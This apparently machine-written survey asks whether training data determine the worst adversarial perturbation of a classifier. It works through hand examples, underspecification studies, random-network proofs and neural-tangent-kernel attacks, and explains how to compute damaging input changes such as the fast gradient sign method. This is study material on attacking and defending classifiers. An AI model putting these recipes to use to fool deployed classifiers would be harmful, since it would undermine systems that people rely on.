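# Whether training data determine the worst adversarial perturbation of an input

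## What a worst-case perturbation is and what could determine it

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all modern classifiers are built by training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs match examples that people have labelled. The trained model can label almost every new input correctly and still mislabel one that someone has slightly altered on purpose. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example, and it often looks identical to the original to a person. A worst-case perturbation is one that does the most harm of all the small alterations available to an attacker. Whether the training data determine which alteration that is depends a good deal on what else is held fixed.

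Attacks of this sort are older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early instances to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that linear spam filters were vulnerable to them. The modern literature starts with two groups who worked independently. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that barely visible changes made deep image classifiers fail, and that the same altered images often fooled networks with a different architecture or different training examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but went online later, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past several kinds of classifier. Researchers at first suspected that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. Goodfellow,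 Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that the networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions, whose output can change a lot when many inputs each change slightly.

### The loss, the perturbation set and robust error

Write f for the trained model, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the change that an attacker adds. A loss function L turns the model's output and the correct label into a single number, which is low when the model puts high confidence on the correct label and high when it does not. (The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label.) The perturbation set S contains every change that the attacker may make. The worst-case perturbation is the member of S that makes the loss largest:

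δ* = argmax over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their account of robust training around this maximisation. The attacker searches for the δ that maximises the loss, and the defender looks for weights that keep that maximum low. The training data do not appear in the formula and affect the worst-case δ only through f.

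The analyst chooses S, and a different choice will generally give a different worst case even when the model and data stay the same. Two sets are most common for images. The ℓ∞ set of size ε lets all pixels change at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 set limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues motivated the ℓ∞ set by the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel already discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Both sets only roughly capture what "looks the same to a person", and Mądry and colleagues left better notions of visual similarity to later work. Neither set suits text, because words change in discrete steps and, as NIST points out, the altered text has to preserve the meaning of the original.

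The doctoral thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) defines U(x) as the set of altered inputs available to the attacker and requires only that it be non-empty. The robust error of a classifier h, which Montasser calls robust risk, is the probability, over a randomly drawn input x with label y, that at least one z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y. If U(x) includes x itself, ordinary mistakes count too. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

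The permitted change with the highest loss may not cause an error, even when another permitted change does. With two classes, the change with the highest cross-entropy flips a correct label if any permitted change does, but this can fail with three. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. A change that leaves the model with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 keeps the correct class most probable, at a cross-entropy of 1.08, whereas a change that leaves 0.45, 0.55 and 0 produces an error at a cross-entropy of 0.80. Anyone who mainly cares about errors can avoid this problem with a loss that measures the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

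### The smallest successful perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, rather than the most damaging change of a fixed size. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define a similar minimum size for a two-class model that classifies by the sign of a score f(x). It is the ℓ2 length of the shortest r for which f(x) and f(x + r) have different signs. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term "pointwise robustness" for the corresponding threshold, the smallest ε at which the classifier stops being robust at x.

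The two problems give the same information about whether an attack can succeed. If the smallest successful perturbation has length 0.19, a budget of 0.2 is enough for an error and a budget of 0.18 is not. Chan (2020), in lecture notes from Purdue University, can therefore present minimum distance and maximum loss as equivalent forms of attack. But the perturbations themselves may point in different directions. Suppose a model's decision boundary lies 0.1 to the left of an input, with the loss rising slowly beyond it, and also 0.15 to the right, where the loss rises steeply. The smallest successful perturbation goes left, while the worst-case perturbation with a budget of 0.2 goes right. A finding about one therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

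### A linear model, worked by hand

The worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier is simple enough to calculate by hand. For example, a model with weights (3, −1, 2) multiplies each input number by its weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), whose correct answer is "positive", scores 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. If each number can move by up to ε = 0.2, the perturbation that lowers the score most subtracts 0.2 from every number with a positive weight and adds 0.2 to every number with a negative weight. This perturbation, (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), lowers the score by 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2 to −0.5, so the model now answers "negative". The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), rises from 0.40 to 0.97.

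For any linear model under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst perturbation likewise moves each input by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under an ℓ2 limit, the worst perturbation points opposite the weight vector. In this example it is roughly (−0.16, 0.05, −0.11) and lowers the score by 0.2 × √14, or about 0.75, which is barely enough to cross zero. The smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, about 0.187 here, and points in the same direction as the worst one, as it does for any linear model under this norm.

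Three inputs hardly show how bad this gets. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the ℓ∞ worst case shifts the score by εmn. The change to each pixel stays at ε while the total damage grows with the number of pixels. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the clean images wrong, and 99% of them once the attacker could move each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign recipe is exact for such a model, which makes the 99% its true robust error on those images and not just a lower estimate. (Applied to the gradient of a deep network, the recipe becomes the fast gradient sign method, and there it is only an approximation.)

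Finding (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) requires ε, the correct label and the signs of the three weights, but not the training data. The training data without the weights may not be enough. A second model, with weights (1, 1, 4), also gives the input a score of 0.7, so if the training set consisted of this one labelled input, both models would fit it equally well. The second model's worst ℓ∞ change also lowers its score by 1.2, but that change is (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2), which lowers the second number instead of raising it. The first model's worst change still fools the second model, because it lowers that model's score by 0.8, to −0.1.

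### Four readings of the question

The position that the training data leave the worst-case perturbation open concerns what can be determined from the data alone, with no information about how anyone will train on them. Many models fit the same data but have different worst cases, as the weights (3, −1, 2) and (1, 1, 4) illustrate. This position is compatible with quite strong limits on the perturbation's size. Fawzi and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average size of the smallest successful perturbation for linear classifiers, whatever the training procedure. For a classifier with few errors and two equally common classes, the bound is small when the average inputs of the two classes are close together. The bound limits how robust any accurate linear model can be, but it does not identify the perturbation that breaks a particular model.

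Specifying the training rule as well as the data considerably narrows the range of possible models. The training rule covers the architecture, the loss, the optimiser and the random seed, which typically sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. If the seed is included and the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly, rerunning the training reproduces the model. Leaving the seed out raises the more interesting statistical question of how much the worst-case perturbation varies between training runs. The position that data and training rule together fix the perturbation is a claim about that variation.

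Most of the evidence on this data-plus-rule reading comes from transfer, where an attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate model and tries it on the target. Mądry and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the training set and the rough architecture but has no direct access to the network. NIST classifies attacks with such partial knowledge as "gray-box." *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes attackers with even less knowledge, who trained a surrogate classifier on surrogate data and still evaded the target reliably. But a successful transfer doesn't show that the perturbation is the worst one for the target. For example, the change (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) fooled the model with weights (1, 1, 4) but was not the worst change for it.

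Someone with the finished model and unlimited computation can find a worst-case perturbation without the training data. The model, the loss, the perturbation set and the labelled input together determine the maximum loss. For a continuous loss on either of the standard sets, this maximum always exists, though more than one perturbation may reach it. Researchers have computed exact answers for some real models. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) reviews work that checks networks with integer programming and with SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. *Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* derives solutions, some of them in closed form, for a range of problems that includes two-layer networks. On this reading, the worst case is determined, and the only open question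 is how much computation it takes to find.

Exact search takes too much computation for people who test large models in practice, so they use heuristic attacks. Szegedy and colleagues had already described the exact search as hard, and Mądry and colleagues warned that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most damaging example. But when Mądry and colleagues started a gradient-based attack from 100,000 random points around an image, the runs ended at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They granted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradients do not lead. The trained model determines the worst case however much computing is available, but testers may not know whether they have found it.

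The claims that the data do not determine the worst case and that the model does can therefore both be true, because only in the second are the weights given. It can also be true both that the maximum is computable and that no practical attack is sure to reach it. Researchers can still disagree about how similar the worst cases are in models that share their data and training rule but not their seed, partly because they can disagree about whether "similar" should mean the same direction, the same amount of damage or only successful transfer. They can also disagree about how far the best practical attacks fall short of the true maximum, which an exact solver can measure directly on networks small enough for it to finish.

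## The case that training data leave the perturbation open

The linear models with weights (3, −1, 2) and (1, 1, 4) fit the same labelled input but have different worst-case perturbations. The case that training data leave the perturbation open makes the same point about finite samples in general. Say that a classifier fits a sample if it gives every point in the sample the right label. The argument then runs as follows:

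1. A finite sample fixes a fitting classifier's answers only at the sampled points.
2. Many different classifiers fit the same sample.
3. At a given input, some of those classifiers have different worst-case perturbations.
4. So no procedure that receives only the sample can return the right perturbation for all of them.

The claim that training data leave the worst perturbation open is an inference from several separate results, most of which come from work on other questions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to making it, but that paper tries to explain why models that pass the same tests behave differently in deployment, and adversarial perturbation is only one of its examples.

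If two classifiers fit the same sample but have different worst perturbations for the same input, any answer based on the sample alone is wrong for at least one of them. That inference is sound, but people can still dispute how much the perturbations really differ and whether fitting the sample is enough to make a classifier relevant.

### Three training points, two classifiers

Suppose the training set consists of three points in the plane: (0, 0), labelled minus, and (4, 0) and (0, 3), both labelled plus. One simple classifier, nearest neighbour, gives each input the label of the nearest training point. That point is (0, 0) wherever the first coordinate is below 2 and the second is below 1.5, so the classifier outputs minus in that region and plus everywhere else.

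Another classifier separates the labels with the straight line that leaves the widest possible margin. The closest point to (0, 0) on the segment joining the two plus points is (1.44, 1.92), at a distance of 2.4. The widest-margin line crosses the gap between these two points halfway and at a right angle, so its equation is 3x + 4y = 6, and the nearest training points on each side are 1.2 away from it.

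Both classifiers get all three training points right, and both answer minus at the new point (0.5, 0.5). For nearest neighbour, the closest edge of the minus region is straight above, at height 1.5, so the smallest successful perturbation is (0, 1.0). For the line, 3x + 4y comes to 3.5 at this point, which is 2.5 short of 6. Dividing by 5, the length of the vector (3, 4), gives a distance of 0.5, and the smallest successful perturbation is (0.3, 0.4). (Strictly, both changes land exactly on a boundary, and a hair more is needed to cross it.)

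An attacker with a budget of 0.7 can therefore fool the line at this input but not nearest neighbour. The direction of the change matters too. The change (0.3, 0.4) moves the point to (0.8, 0.9), well inside the region where nearest neighbour assigns minus, and stretching the change to length 1.0 still leaves the point in that region. The change (0, 1.0) does fool the line, but it is twice as long as it needs to be. Even at the training point (0, 0), where the label is certain, the smallest successful perturbation is (0, 1.5) for nearest neighbour and (0.72, 0.96) for the line.

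Nothing is special about these two classifiers. Take nearest neighbour and switch its answer to plus inside a tiny disc of radius 0.05 around (0.4, 0.5). The altered classifier still fits all three training points, but now the change (−0.05, 0) is enough to break it at (0.5, 0.5). Moving the disc moves the perturbation, so the three training points are compatible with a smallest successful perturbation in any direction whatever. (Nobody would build this classifier on purpose, and a critic of the argument will say so.)

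Knowing the classifier's answer at every point in the plane, not just at three, would determine the smallest successful perturbation but not always the worst-case one. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) start with a two-class model that answers by the sign of a score, and an unrelated function g that must be bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. They prove that there is another model that gives the same answer everywhere, but whose score has the same gradient as g except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary. To construct it, they shift g by a constant in each region where the answer stays the same, so that it has the right sign throughout the region, and then join the pieces near the boundary.

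Two such models have the same smallest successful perturbations, since those depend only on where the answer changes. But when the budget is too small to reach the band, g determines exactly where the loss rises and falls, and g was arbitrary. This freedom doesn't affect error counts, because no perturbation within such a budget causes an error, but it does affect gradient-based attacks, which use the slope at the starting point to choose a direction.

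### Which changes the attacker may make

So far the attacker could move the point in any direction, and the size of a perturbation was its Euclidean length. The training points don't specify either rule. If the attacker can change only the first coordinate of (0.5, 0.5), the smallest successful perturbation becomes (1.5, 0) for nearest neighbour and about (0.83, 0) for the line.

More data would not reveal the perturbation set. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied a learner that must produce a robust classifier without knowing the perturbation set. The learner can give a perfect attacker a classifier and a labelled example, and the attacker either confirms that no permitted change causes an error or returns one that does. They prove that for any class of classifiers, there is a distribution of labelled inputs on which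 every learner needs a minimum number of these answers for some perturbation set, even though the class contains a classifier with no robust error. This minimum applies even to a learner that knows the distribution completely, which is as good as having infinitely many clean examples.

Their proof uses classifiers that each place a cutoff at a different position along an ordered list of inputs. They build a matching collection of perturbation sets from these cutoffs and pick one at random, which the learner must identify. If the class contains a million such cutoffs, the bound is about 10 answers from the attacker, and clean data cannot reduce that number.

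A learner can do much more with access to an attacker. In the simplest of their algorithms, the learner goes through the training set, showing the attacker each example along with the current classifier. Whenever the attacker returns a damaging input, the learner adds it to the data with the original label and updates the classifier. The learner stops after a full pass in which the attacker finds nothing. A class of classifiers is robustly learnable from a perfect attacker exactly when it is learnable online, meaning that some learner makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of examples that a member of the class labels correctly. This limit, the Littlestone dimension, also caps the number of updates.

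The condition is a demanding one. For n cutoffs the Littlestone dimension is log₂ n, so it has no upper limit for the class of all cutoffs on a continuous line, about as simple a class as there is. (A learner who knows the perturbation set in advance can manage that class from samples alone.)

For an imperfect attacker, such as a heuristic attack program, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee only a low error against future attacks by that same attacker, and only if it doesn't learn or adapt. They also consider a defender who watches a live attacker and updates after every successful attack. Whatever the attacker tries, the number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. In all of these settings, the missing information about the perturbation set comes from the attacker's behaviour.

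### Which answer is correct near an input

The definition of a worst-case perturbation holds the label y fixed while the input changes. A training example supports that label only at x. The definition also assumes that y is still correct at x + δ, and the sample provides no evidence for or against this assumption.

In the three-point example, moving (0.5, 0.5) by (0.3, 0.45) gives (0.8, 0.95), which the line classifies as plus and nearest neighbour still classifies as minus. If nearest neighbour matches the true rule, the attack has made the line misclassify the point. If the line matches the true rule, the move changed the correct label, and nearest neighbour is wrong. The three labelled points don't determine which case holds.

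Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes that should alter a model's answer but don't, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their program takes a digit, searches the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and edits the original towards it within a fixed limit per pixel. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and untouched digits, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the program's edits and 88% of the hand edits succeeded.

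They then tested a model with a certificate. For 87% of ordinary test digits, its designers had proved that the model gives the correct label and that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel alters that label. On the hand-edited digits, the model agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct. The model kept its original answer, as the certificate guarantees, after the edits changed which digit people saw.

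Hardening a model can make this worse. On the program's successful edits at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while none of five hardened models did better than 27%, though several of them were built for smaller or different changes. The training data allow models whose answers stay the same when the digit changes, because the digits in MNIST are so uniform. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than one half, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well within MNIST, even under changes of 0.4, but is presumably useless for recognising an 8 in general.

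A better measure of distance would avoid the problem if it placed every image of the same thing closer to x than any image of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, since a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would never be wrong. A limit of 0.4 per pixel is very generous, and most image research uses far smaller ones. But the size at which a change starts to affect the meaning varies from input to input, and it can be low for photographs that contain small objects. In both cases a person has to supply the answer, because the labels in the sample cover only the sampled points.

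### Models that match on ordinary data and diverge elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. In their simplest example, an epidemic model, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D individually, so many pairs of values fit the counts equally well but can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

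D'Amour and colleagues come closest to adversarial perturbations in a theoretical analysis of a network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random, and training sets only the second layer. When there are more hidden units than examples, many second-layer weights fit the data exactly, and the training rule picks the smallest. Two networks that differ only in their random first layer have indistinguishable error on ordinary data, yet their prediction functions differ nearly as much as two functions with that error can. For a given network, the researchers could find a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled its error but barely changed the error of an independently drawn network.

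This supports the third premise quite directly, but not fully. The shift is one constant vector added to every test input, whereas a real attacker computes a separate change for each. The task was also to predict a number rather than a class. It remains open how well the second network would withstand changes computed separately for each input to attack the first network.

The evidence from full-size image models is broader but less specific. The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the corrupted ones. On average,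 two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and about half of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in unusual positions and settings. A larger model with far more pre-training was more accurate, but its accuracy also varied more on low-contrast images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.1 on ordinary ones.

The experiment shows that large parts of a model's behaviour depend on the seed, at least away from ordinary photographs, and that the usual test would never reveal this. Pixelation and unusual camera angles are not worst cases, though, because no one chose them to hurt a particular model.

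To find models that fit equally well but respond to different changes, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, trained several small networks together and penalised them whenever their input gradients pointed along the same line. For a very small ℓ2 budget, the worst-case perturbation lies along this gradient, so if two networks have perpendicular gradients, the change that most harms one hardly moves the other's score. The overlap between gradients, which runs from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel, fell to about 0 on four of five standard datasets and to 0.3 on the fifth, with no loss of accuracy on any of them compared with ordinary training. For those tasks, the third premise therefore holds for real models as well as in the plane.

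In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained networks on collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Any one tile was enough to work out the label. Ordinary training produced a network that relied on the handwritten digit and did no better than chance when only another tile carried the label. When they trained eight networks with a penalty for similar gradients and a second penalty for gradients that pointed away from natural variation in the images, different networks learned to use different tiles. After fine-tuning, the best reached 91% accuracy on the house numbers and 81% on the clothing. A network that relies on the digit and one that relies on the clothing can both fit the training set, but an attacker would have to alter different parts of the image to fool them.

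The second penalty was necessary because, without it, the networks achieved different gradients by each relying on one or a few pixels, which Teney and colleagues compare to adversarial examples. They also restrict their formal definition of underspecification to natural inputs because, they argue, virtually every conceivable model would otherwise be severely underspecified. An attacker need not stay within natural inputs, and adversarial changes usually produce images that no camera would take, where the data constrain a model least.

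Ordinary testing cannot be relied on to determine the worst perturbation either, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that two models can differ greatly in robustness even when no efficient test can distinguish them.

### Networks that have never seen data

Before training, a network's weights are usually random. Its classifications are useless at that point, but it already has adversarial examples. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, traces a series of proofs of this back to his earlier work with Shacham, which covered networks whose layers get narrower from input to output.

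The two-layer case shows how it works. The network's score is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and the weights aᵢ and wᵢ are random. Suppose the input consists of d numbers of typical size 1, so that its length is about √d. With the usual scaling of the weights, the score is of order 1, and so is the length of its gradient. If the score behaves roughly like a linear function along the gradient, a step of length about 1 in the right direction is enough to flip its sign. Relative to the input, that step has a size of 1/√d. For an image made up of 10,000 numbers this is about 1%, give or take a constant factor.

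The difficult part is proving that the score is close to linear along the step. Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved this for networks whose width grows more slowly than exponentially with d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width, partly by requiring the score to be nearly linear only along the gradient rather than in the whole neighbourhood of the input. Daniely extended the result to convolutional networks, which many image classifiers use, but his proof shows only that the damaging change exists, not how to find it.

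The direction of the step matters most here. Montanari and Wu split the gradient into a part along the input x and a part at right angles to it. The part along x has length of order 1/√d. The other part has length of order 1, and its direction is completely random among those at right angles to x. Two networks with independently drawn weights therefore have almost perpendicular gradients at the same input. When the input has 10,000 numbers, the cosine of the angle between the gradients is typically around 0.01.

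A direction chosen without knowing the weights is nearly useless to an attacker. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved that an input moved in a direction fixed in advance must very probably go a distance comparable to its own length before a random network changes its answer. The best direction requires only about 1/√n of that length, where n is the number of values in the input, but the attacker has to know the weights to find it.

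The calculation for random networks does, however, predict the size of the smallest successful perturbation fairly well for trained networks too. De Palma and colleagues trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones and to separate two groups of photographs, then compared them with untrained networks of the same design. Training left the typical distance to an adversarial example almost unchanged for the digits and cut it by a factor of about three for the photographs. Someone who knew the architecture and the number of pixels but had never seen the training set could have guessed the rough size of the perturbation, but not its direction.

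Random networks show that vulnerability doesn't need data, which makes it less plausible that the data alone could determine its form. They don't fit any sample, so they are not instances of the second premise. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that networks remain vulnerable after training with any algorithm, as long as the training is "lazy", meaning that the network keeps behaving like its linear approximation around the random starting weights. How far this applies to networks used in practice depends on how lazy their training is.

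### Whether training chooses freely

A critic can grant all of this and still deny that it matters. The second premise covers every classifier that fits the sample, including nearest neighbour with a disc punched into it, which no one trains. A given training rule leads to one of the countless classifiers that fit. If the rule nearly always produces classifiers that break in the same way, the others make no practical difference. In the three-point example, an engineer who chooses the widest-margin line gets 3x + 4y = 6 every time, and the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) then follows from the training points by arithmetic. Gradient descent tends towards particular solutions even when the loss doesn't favour them, which researchers call implicit bias.

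Some of the evidence for this case also supports the opposing view. Ross and colleagues had to add a penalty to get networks with perpendicular gradients. When they instead retrained with only a new random start, the networks were essentially identical on their two-dimensional test problems, and the overlap between gradients was 0.9 or more on the five real datasets. The random-feature result of D'Amour and colleagues does support the case that training data leave the perturbation open. Their two networks had the same training data and the same rule for choosing among exact fits, and differed only in a random first layer, yet each was vulnerable to a shift that barely harmed the other.

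The critic therefore has to show that the random seed makes little difference to the worst-case perturbation in the large networks people actually train, because showing that training follows a rule isn't enough. Even then, the engineer would have to decide which changes an attacker may make, and how large they can be before the correct answer is different.

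## The case that data and training rule together fix the perturbation

Researchers can write down a damaging perturbation before training the model if the network is very wide and learns in small steps, or if it has two layers and trains for a very long time on nearly orthogonal examples. The formulas use the labelled examples and a few facts about the architecture, but not the trained weights or the random seed. These results are the strongest support for the view that the many other classifiers that fit the data make no practical difference.

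### The neural tangent kernel

In the "lazy" training that came up with random networks, the weights move so little that the output at an input x stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

Here g(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. The output can be nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the weights. Since training adjusts only the weights, its outcome can be derived analytically.

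A training step that raises the output at one input x′ also changes the output at x, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two lists:

Θ(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel. In a narrow network, it depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that in the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled initial weights and a small learning rate, Θ depends only on the architecture and stays constant during training.

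For one simple architecture the kernel is short enough to write out. Each hidden unit computes max(0, w · x), a function called ReLU, and the network adds up the units' outputs with fixed random signs. The kernel is then

Θ(x, x′) = (1/2 − θ/2π) x · x′

where θ is the angle between the two inputs in radians. The bracket is the share of randomly drawn hidden units that are active, meaning above zero, on both inputs.

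If such a network trains to completion on squared error, its average prediction over random starts is

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where X stands for the training inputs and Y for their labels, +1 or −1. Θ(X, X) is the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs, and Θ(x, X) is the row of values between x and each of them. The prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. Stopping early adds one factor that depends on the training time.

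### A perturbation without a model

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, turned this prediction into an attack. They pass f(x) through the logistic function σ to get a probability and measure the cross-entropy against the true label y. By the chain rule, the gradient of that loss with respect to the input is

(σ(f(x)) − ŷ) ∇f(x)

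where ŷ is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. Since σ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor in front is negative for positive inputs and positive for negative ones, so its sign is always −y. The best single step under an ℓ∞ limit of ε is therefore

δ = −yε · sign(∇f(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method, with the kernel's prediction in place of the trained network.

The formula doesn't use a network's weights, and two training points are enough to work through it. Let (1, 0) have the label plus and (0, 1) the label minus. The points are perpendicular, so the kernel between them is 0, and the kernel of each with itself is 1/2. The prediction is then twice the input's kernel with the plus point minus twice its kernel with the minus point. At the new input (0.8, 0.6), whose correct label is plus, the prediction is 0.21 and its gradient is about (1.06, −1.06). With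 a budget of 0.15, the formula gives the change (−0.15, 0.15). That moves the input to (0.65, 0.75), where the prediction is −0.11, which gives the wrong label.

Tsilivis and Kempe then checked whether networks of finite width fail in the predicted way. They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units to recognise the ten MNIST digits, and to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained three networks with different seeds, in small steps on the full training set. Throughout training, the networks' loss gradients lined up closely with those computed from the kernel. Perturbations made from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as those computed from the network itself, and by the end of training both kinds reduced it to 0%. The perturbations could change each pixel by at most 0.3 for the digits and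 8/255 for the photographs.

The seed made very little difference. Gradients from networks with different starts clustered around the kernel's gradient, which is what the critic needs to show, at least for this kind of network. But the agreement is partly due to Tsilivis and Kempe's method, since they started from small weights and subtracted each network's initial output before comparing. A trained network keeps some trace of the random function it computed before training, because training corrects that function at the training inputs but not fully elsewhere. Untrained networks have almost perpendicular gradients, so the seed would matter more under a training rule with larger starting outputs.

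Both kinds of perturbation were also computed in a single step. The kernel's prediction changes nonlinearly with the input, so the best first step may not reach the highest loss within the budget. An accuracy of 0% shows that the step nearly always succeeds, but not that it is the worst perturbation.

The kernel formula also shows where the perturbation comes from. The eigenvectors of the table Θ(X, X) are patterns across the training set that the network learns independently of one another, and the prediction is a sum with one part for each eigenvector. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the parts with the largest eigenvalues, which training fits first, tend to be robust to small perturbations. These parts looked much the same across seven architectures. Many of the others predict the label on new images, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Researchers call such patterns non-robust features.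 Dropping the fragile parts gave some robustness when classifying cars against planes, but on the ten digits no selection of parts gave both useful accuracy and robustness.

Ordinary image networks mostly don't train lazily. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a deeper convolutional network as it trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the kernel rotated considerably at first and then more slowly. The initial kernel therefore doesn't describe the trained model, and computing the later kernel requires the trained weights, which the method was supposed to avoid using.

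### Where very long training leads

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, make no assumption about width and let the weights move as far as they like. Their networks have two layers of weights:

N(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Both losses keep falling as the scores grow but never reach zero, so the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Doubling all the parameters quadruples every score but doesn't change the classification, which depends only on the direction of θ, the full list of parameters.

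Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where that direction goes. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow converges in direction to a candidate solution of this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

"Candidate" means the point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of first-order equations that some non-optimal points also satisfy. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, which amounts to maximising the margin relative to the size of the weights. For a linear classifier, the solution is the widest-margin boundary, as in the three-point example. With a hidden layer, the boundary can be close to the examples even when the weights are small.

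To see why, take 3,333 training inputs, each a list of 10,000 numbers with length 100, all at right angles to one another. Label 1,667 of them plus and 1,666 minus. Now build a network with one hidden unit per example, which adds to the score if the example is plus and subtracts from it if the example is minus. Give unit j the weights 2xⱼ/10,000 and the bias −1. The unit receives +1 at its own example and −1, safely below its threshold, at all the others. Vardi and colleagues prove that such a network withstands every change shorter than about 25. (For exactly orthogonal inputs, it even withstands anything shorter than 50.)

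Halving the weights and setting the biases to zero leaves all the scores unchanged, because each unit still receives 1 at its own example. The smaller parameters make this network better by the margin criterion. But at every example, all the other units are now exactly at their thresholds. Adding 0.0012 times each of the 1,666 minus inputs to a plus example makes every minus unit output 0.0012. Together they subtract 2, so the score falls from 1 to −1. The change has length 4.9. In the network with biases of −1, the same change leaves every minus unit off and the score at 1.

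### One vector for the whole dataset

The network with zero biases is only an illustration, since gradient flow would not leave every bias at exactly zero. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers the networks to which gradient flow does converge. It assumes that all m inputs have length √d, where d is the number of values in each, and that m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different inputs. With orthogonal inputs and d = 10,000, that allows exactly 3,333 examples. Every network that satisfies the KKT conditions then gives the wrong answer on every training example after a shift by the same vector,

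z = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

for some positive number η. The attacker subtracts z from plus examples and adds it to minus examples. When the classes are the same size, z is parallel to the difference between the two class averages.

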